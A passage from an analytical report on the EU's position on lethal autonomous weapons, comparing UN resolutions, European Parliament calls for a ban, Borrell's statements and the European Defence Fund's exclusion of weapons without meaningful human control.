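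Poland had co-sponsored the American draft articles of March 2023, along with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The American delegation told the First Committee that states would have to finish clarifying how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, as the articles had begun to do, before they could responsibly negotiate a treaty. Australia also thought it was too early to negotiate one. In explaining Poland's vote, its delegate looked forward to discussing how to apply IHL but neither supported nor rejected a treaty. Co-sponsoring the articles therefore does not by itself show that Poland shared the whole American argument.

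The ICRC drew the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. In its reply to the Secretary-General, it wrote that IHL already limits autonomous weapons, but that states disagree about what those limits are and so need new rules to create legal certainty. The American argument has some force, because negotiators who disagree about the existing law may write a treaty that hides the disagreement. But a non-binding clarification would let each government keep its own reading. If the aim is certainty, the ICRC has the better case, although a treaty would create certainty only among the states that joined.

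The EU's common text does not settle whether existing law is enough or how long states should wait for a result from the Geneva talks, so Austria, France and Poland could all agree to its two tiers.

By October 2024 the common wording on control had moved closer to the American position. On 23 October the EU used the softer phrase "appropriate levels of human control" in the First Committee, and it used the phrase again in Geneva about three weeks later. The United States had asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its reply to the Secretary-General. The same EEAS text called the CCW "the relevant international forum". It took note of the Secretary-General's report, a neutral phrase in UN usage, but welcomed the large number of contributions, which it said confirmed "a wide array of views".

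### The resolutions of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Two weeks later the First Committee approved a second resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations that campaigns for a treaty, reported in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that the resolution provided for talks in New York in 2025, open to all states. The Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024, two days after Borrell left office, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2024) called this a record number in favour. The talks were informal consultations, which gave states a second forum for discussion but still no mandate to negotiate.

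In 2025 the Assembly came closer to calling for negotiations. It adopted Resolution 80/57 on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The Assembly still left the work to the CCW parties in Geneva, but asked them to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution also notes the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding two-tier instrument and reaffirms that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with IHL.

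Fewer EU governments co-sponsored the 2025 draft. When the First Committee voted that November, the co-sponsors listed by Stop Killer Robots included Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta, but not the other 11 member states that had co-sponsored in 2023, among them Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Automated Decision Research records that six of the 11, including Germany and Italy, had joined Brazil's statement two months earlier, in which the signatories declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW". Opposition to negotiations therefore cannot fully explain the drop in co-sponsors. The six may have preferred to press for negotiations in Geneva, even though the resolution also directed the work there.

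By the end of October 2026, 163 states had supported a further General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. About three weeks later, the CCW conference reached its compromise in Geneva.

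## The European Parliament's call for a ban, Borrell's reply and the defence funding rule

The European Parliament asked for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons more than a year before Borrell took office, and its members repeated the request during his term. The member states did not include the request in the EU's common statements, but they accepted one of the Parliament's central phrases, "meaningful human control", in the law on joint defence research.

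### The resolution of 2018

On 12 September 2018 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Six political groups had tabled it, including the centre-right European People's Party, the Socialists and the Greens. According to Parliament's official summary, *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), MEPs defined LAWS as weapons that select and attack individual targets without "meaningful human control" over these critical functions. Their examples ranged from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight.

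The ICRC first defines autonomous weapons and then asks which of them states should ban. The Parliament defined LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control, so its call to ban all of them is narrower than it sounds. As Santopinto points out, MEPs also left autonomous anti-aircraft systems out of the definition. They stated that EU forces operated no LAWS at the time, which would be hard to defend under the ICRC's definition because it includes ships' close-in guns.

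MEPs made two main requests. They wanted governments to adopt a common position before the CCW parties met that November, one that would ensure meaningful human control "including during deployment" (quoted in Conn, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, 2018). They also urged the High Representative, the member states and the Council to work towards negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" prohibiting LAWS (quoted in *Crunch Time*, a 2019 report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX).

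Mogherini had presented the EU's four points to the Parliament the day before the vote. The EEAS later wrote that the resolution reflected this position. The two agree on human control, but the resolution calls for a ban and none of the four points does.

### Whether the 2021 resolution is consistent

On 20 January 2021 MEPs adopted a longer resolution on civil and military uses of artificial intelligence by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*. In the adopted text, available in Bulgarian as the European Parliament's *Изкуствен интелект* (2021), MEPs recalled the 2018 definition and the call for negotiations on a prohibition (paragraph 27) and demanded a ban on "killer robots" (paragraph 29). But they also included rules for using the weapons they wanted banned, writing in paragraph 34 that armies should use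 LAWS only as a last resort and that the weapons are lawful only under "strict human control", with a person able to take over at any time.

Paragraph 37 allows the use of LAWS in clearly defined cases, under authorisation procedures that a state has set out in advance and made accessible to the public or at least to its parliament. MEPs also proposed bringing them under the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports, so they apparently expected some of these weapons to exist.

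Taken literally, the paragraphs contradict each other, because a weapon under strict human control is not a LAWS as defined in paragraph 27. Paragraphs 34 and 37 make sense only if they use "LAWS" more broadly, for any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself. On that reading, MEPs wanted to ban weapons outside human control and restrict the rest, which is close to the two-tier approach the EU backed 18 months later.

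The two bans still differ in scope. The prohibition in paragraph 27 covers weapons without *meaningful* control, while the absolute ban in paragraph 34 covers only systems "without any human control". An operator who has ten seconds to press a stop button has some control, but perhaps not meaningful control, so the weapon could fall under the first ban but not the second.

Paragraph 27 seems to require both a human decision and human control, though Santopinto sees another ambiguity here because MEPs refer first to one and then to the other. The decision to select a target and take lethal action "must always be made by human operators exercising meaningful control". This is stricter than the EU's letter of June 2021, which would let the decision to deploy the weapon count as the human decision. Paragraph 27 would rule out even the tank-hunting drone in the invented example, unless the operator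 chose each tank.

Party politics explains some of the confusion. A member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group led the work on the report, and the centre-left S&D Group, which includes Borrell's party, voted against it. Marcos Ros Sempere, who followed the file for the S&D, accused the far right and the conservatives of using the report to "muddy the waters" of the position taken in 2018. The S&D also thought the text too weak on facial recognition. Since some of the 274 opponents found the text too permissive, the smaller majority in 2021 is poor evidence that support for a ban had fallen. Santopinto's conclusion that MEPs softened their position over the years is true of the wording but not of everyone who voted.

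The European Parliament's press service had already emphasised that LAWS could be lawful. After the Legal Affairs Committee approved the draft by 16 votes to 4, the press release *Artificial Intelligence* led with the point that LAWS would be lawful only under human control. It mentioned a ban on social scoring but not on weapons.

### Later resolutions and the limits of the Parliament's power

In their annual resolution on security and defence policy of 17 February 2022, MEPs again insisted on negotiations for a binding treaty to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons", according to Turek's *The European Defence Fund* (2024). A European Parliamentary Research Service briefing on drones (2025) still listed a ban on LAWS among the Parliament's demands, along with meaningful human control over all lethal decisions. It also reported that MEPs supported defence innovation and had proposed an EU drone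 package that included joint procurement and a role for Ukrainian industry. These aims are compatible under the Parliament's definition, since a drone under meaningful human control is not a LAWS.

None of these resolutions binds the Council. Under the Treaty on European Union, MEPs may question the Council and the High Representative and make recommendations to them. The High Representative must ensure that the Parliament's views receive due consideration, but the member states' governments decide the policy. MEPs could therefore call for a ban repeatedly without changing what EU diplomats say in Geneva.

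The Parliament has much more power over ordinary EU legislation, which it adopts jointly with the Council. The AI Act went through that procedure but excludes military uses. Santopinto attributes the exclusion to France and other governments, which wanted to preserve Europe's strategic autonomy by limiting restrictions on AI. He expects the act to affect defence only indirectly, for instance through its rules for drones with both civilian and military uses. MEPs had more success with the European Defence Fund, which funds joint defence research and development.

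### What Borrell answered, and what he wrote himself

Borrell answered written question E-004779/2020 "on behalf of the European Commission" (*Parliamentary question*). His answer refers to the Defence Fund regulation as a draft, so it predates the regulation's adoption on 29 April 2021.

Borrell replied that the EU considered the CCW "the relevant international forum" because it combines diplomatic, legal and military expertise and includes both states and civil society. He said the GGE was working out how to apply its 11 guiding principles, and that states must develop and use all weapons in accordance with international law, including IHL and human rights law. Because the technologies have both civilian and military uses, he added, governments should avoid hampering research and development, "especially innovation in high-technology industries". He also said the Defence Fund would not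 support lethal autonomous weapons that "do not envisage meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans.

Three of Mogherini's four points are recognisable in Borrell's answer. The second, on human decisions, control and accountability, is missing, and the answer mentions human control only as a condition for EU money. The omission may reflect what the MEP had asked, and EU diplomats continued to call for human control in Geneva. Mogherini had also spoken of protecting *civilian* research, but Borrell's answer does not include that limit. Borrell neither accepted nor rejected the Parliament's call for a ban.

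Little of this can be read as Borrell's personal opinion. He answered on behalf of the Commission, and the main passages begin with phrases such as "The EU position is" and "For the EU". Santopinto also attributes to Borrell a "rare public statement" from 2020 that asked for "sufficient" human supervision. This was the EU's statement in Geneva on 28 September, and in the EEAS text the speaker addresses the chair "on behalf of the European Union". Santopinto is probably right that choosing "sufficient" over the Parliament's "meaningful" indicates a less restrictive approach, but it was the member states' approach.

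When MEPs put a question to the Council instead, the member states' ambassadors examine the draft reply. The Council of the European Union's *Replies to questions for written answer submitted to the Council* (2025) lists an April 2025 draft reply to a question by João Oliveira of the Left group on the use of LAWS. The ambassadors were to approve it by a "silence procedure", under which a text passes if no government objects in time.

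Borrell's own views are easier to find in *Defence technologies*, an EEAS blog post from autumn 2024. He wrote it in the first person after a conference in Las Palmas on 20 September. He described the war in Ukraine as a "window into the future of warfare", in which ground robots would do everything from reconnaissance to direct attacks, and swarms of drones costing €500 each could immobilise a tank. He wrote that autonomous weapons already used artificial intelligence, which in Ukraine helped drones avoid obstacles and identify potential targets.

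Borrell concluded that Europe should invest more. The EU and its member states spent €14.4 billion a year on military research and development, compared with €130 billion in the United States, and one Chinese company controlled an estimated 70 per cent of commercial drone production. He proposed more public funding, a larger role for the European Investment Bank and possibly joint debt. He also told the Spanish outlet El Diario that he would ask member states to focus aid to Ukraine on drones and AI, according to *New tools of this war*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

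Borrell's blog post covers investment but does not mention human control, the Geneva talks or a ban. This omission does not amount to a change of policy, because the post was about industrial policy and EU diplomats called for human control in New York that October. However, Mogherini had covered both human control and investment in her 2018 speech to the European Defence Agency.

### What the Defence Fund may not pay for

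*Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), as amended in 2024, gives the Fund about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third for research and two thirds for development. Article 10(6) excludes two kinds of project from funding.

The first exclusion covers products and technologies if international law prohibits their use, development or production. Under the recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* (2018), eligibility should be "subject to developments in international law". If a future treaty banned certain autonomous weapons, projects to develop them could therefore lose their eligibility without any change to the regulation.

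The second exclusion, which Turek quotes in full, applies to actions "for the development of lethal autonomous weapons". Under the regulation, producing or using weapons is not a development action, so the exclusion does not affect what member states build, buy or use with their own money.

The exclusion applies only to weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control". The word "possibility" matters because a weapon that can be set either to require an operator's approval for each strike or to act alone allows meaningful control, and so would seem to be eligible for funding.

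The control must cover "selection and engagement decisions". As worded, this is stricter than the EU's letter of June 2021, because a commander who only decides to deploy the weapon has not clearly controlled its choice of target.

The exclusion then applies only to "strikes against humans". A company may therefore seek funding for a weapon that finds and attacks radars or empty vehicles without human control. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers strikes on a crewed tank, since the target is an object with people inside.

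The rule still allows the Fund to support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". This exception is presumably meant for defences against missiles and drones, which may arrive too fast for an operator to approve each shot.

Turek traces the text from the Commission's original proposal, which mentioned weapons "without any human control over the engagement decisions" only in a recital, a passage that explains a law but imposes no rule itself. The Parliament added a binding exclusion, which at first covered all LAWS without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. The negotiators then added the words "the possibility for", the limit to strikes against humans and the defensive exception. In paragraph 41 of the January 2021 resolution, MEPs welcomed the deal and quoted its wording, but left out "against humans".

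All 27 member states voted for the regulation in the Council. Turek, a lawyer at the Parliament writing in a personal capacity for the campaign group Article 36, argues that some of them had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks and now accepted it as a workable legal test. This argument is useful to put to those governments in Geneva, but the regulation also set up a fund worth billions, and a government could have voted for it to get the money even if it didn't much like the term.

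### Is "meaningful human control" too vague to restrain industry?

Santopinto thinks the funding rule would hardly constrain arms manufacturers. The law requires only that human control be possible, so a company may develop a weapon that can choose and kill on its own, as long as it also provides for a supervisor, who may watch and do nothing. The restriction then falls on the soldiers who use the weapon. If the law required a human decision before each attack, the company could not develop such a weapon.

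Santopinto also objects to the exception for defensive systems. An air defence system that can fire by itself can shoot down piloted aircraft as well as missiles, and it may be adaptable to other targets. Russia has reportedly fired the S-300, an anti-aircraft missile, at targets on the ground in Ukraine. Similar exclusions apply in two other EU defence programmes, one for joint purchases and one for ammunition production. He found no information to suggest that the EU had paid for autonomous lethal technology by April 2024, and wrote that the Commission did not wish to, but that the law would not prevent it.

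Turek provides most of the material for a reply. The regulation already excludes weapons that international law prohibits, so the sentence on LAWS must exclude something more. It would exclude almost nothing if a passive supervisor were enough. The sentence requires meaningful control over the decisions to select and engage a target, and an operator who cannot follow what the machine is doing does not have that control.

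The Commission can also make the phrase more precise through its ethics checks, much as officials and courts clarify vague legal terms such as "reasonable" or "proportionate" by applying them. Applicants must state which functions of a weapon are autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. If the system influences human decisions, they must explain how people will keep "meaningful control over the most important aspects of the decision-making process". The Commission screens these answers with independent experts, orders a fuller assessment if a proposal raises serious ethical issues, and must reject ethically unacceptable proposals.

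That depends on how seriously officials carry out the checks. ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups campaigning against the arms trade, complains that the checks rely mainly on self-assessments by the applicants, mostly companies, and calls these "basically a box-ticking exercise". It reports that several MEPs and the European Ombudsman have raised concerns about the lack of transparency. Turek recommends inviting the Fund's officials to the international talks to explain how they apply the test. Until they do, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the phrase has acquired a clear meaning.

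The reply is persuasive on "meaningful" but does not address "the possibility for". Even if the Commission interprets meaningful control strictly, a company can build a weapon with one mode that allows such control and another that is fully autonomous. Santopinto is right that the text does not stop the technology from being developed, but this is due more to the word "possibility" than to the vagueness of "meaningful".

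### The Parliament's ban and the EU's first tier

The Parliament and the EU's diplomats both wanted to prohibit some autonomous weapons and to work through the CCW, which MEPs called the relevant forum in 2021. The two sides differed on which weapons to prohibit and whether to ask for a treaty.

| | Parliament's ban | EU's first tier | Defence Fund exclusion for LAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | No meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets | No possible use in line with international law | No possibility of meaningful human control in strikes against humans |
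| What it would stop | Development, production and use | Development, production and use | EU funding for development |
| Legal form | Treaty | A commitment, form not stated | Binding EU regulation |
| Defensive systems | Anti-aircraft systems left out | No exception stated | Early warning and countermeasures may receive funding |

The tests can give opposite results. For example, the Parliament would ban an autonomous weapon that hunts warships on an empty stretch of sea and that nobody can supervise after launch. A state might well be able to use that weapon lawfully, which would keep it out of the EU's first tier. The EU would still want it regulated under the second tier, with human control required, but states could keep developing it while they argued about how much control to require.

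A weapon could also pass the Parliament's test but fail the EU's legal test. An example is one whose operator chooses every target but whose explosive is too indiscriminate for any lawful use, though it may not count as an autonomous weapon at all. This gap matters less because existing law already forbids armies to use it.

The Parliament's test is probably more restrictive in practice for weapons that seek out and attack people. A government can defend such a drone under the EU's test by pointing to one sealed front line where its use would be lawful, but the Parliament's test would require it to show that someone meaningfully controls the choice of each target, wherever the drone flies. The government would still be judging its own weapon unless a treaty set up outside verification, and neither the Parliament nor the EU has agreed on how to measure "meaningful" control.

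Some member states came closer to the Parliament's position than the EU as a whole did. In July 2022, France, Germany and five other countries proposed a ban that also depended on whether weapons were under human control, though it resembles the narrow ban in paragraph 34 of the 2021 resolution more than the one MEPs demanded in 2018.
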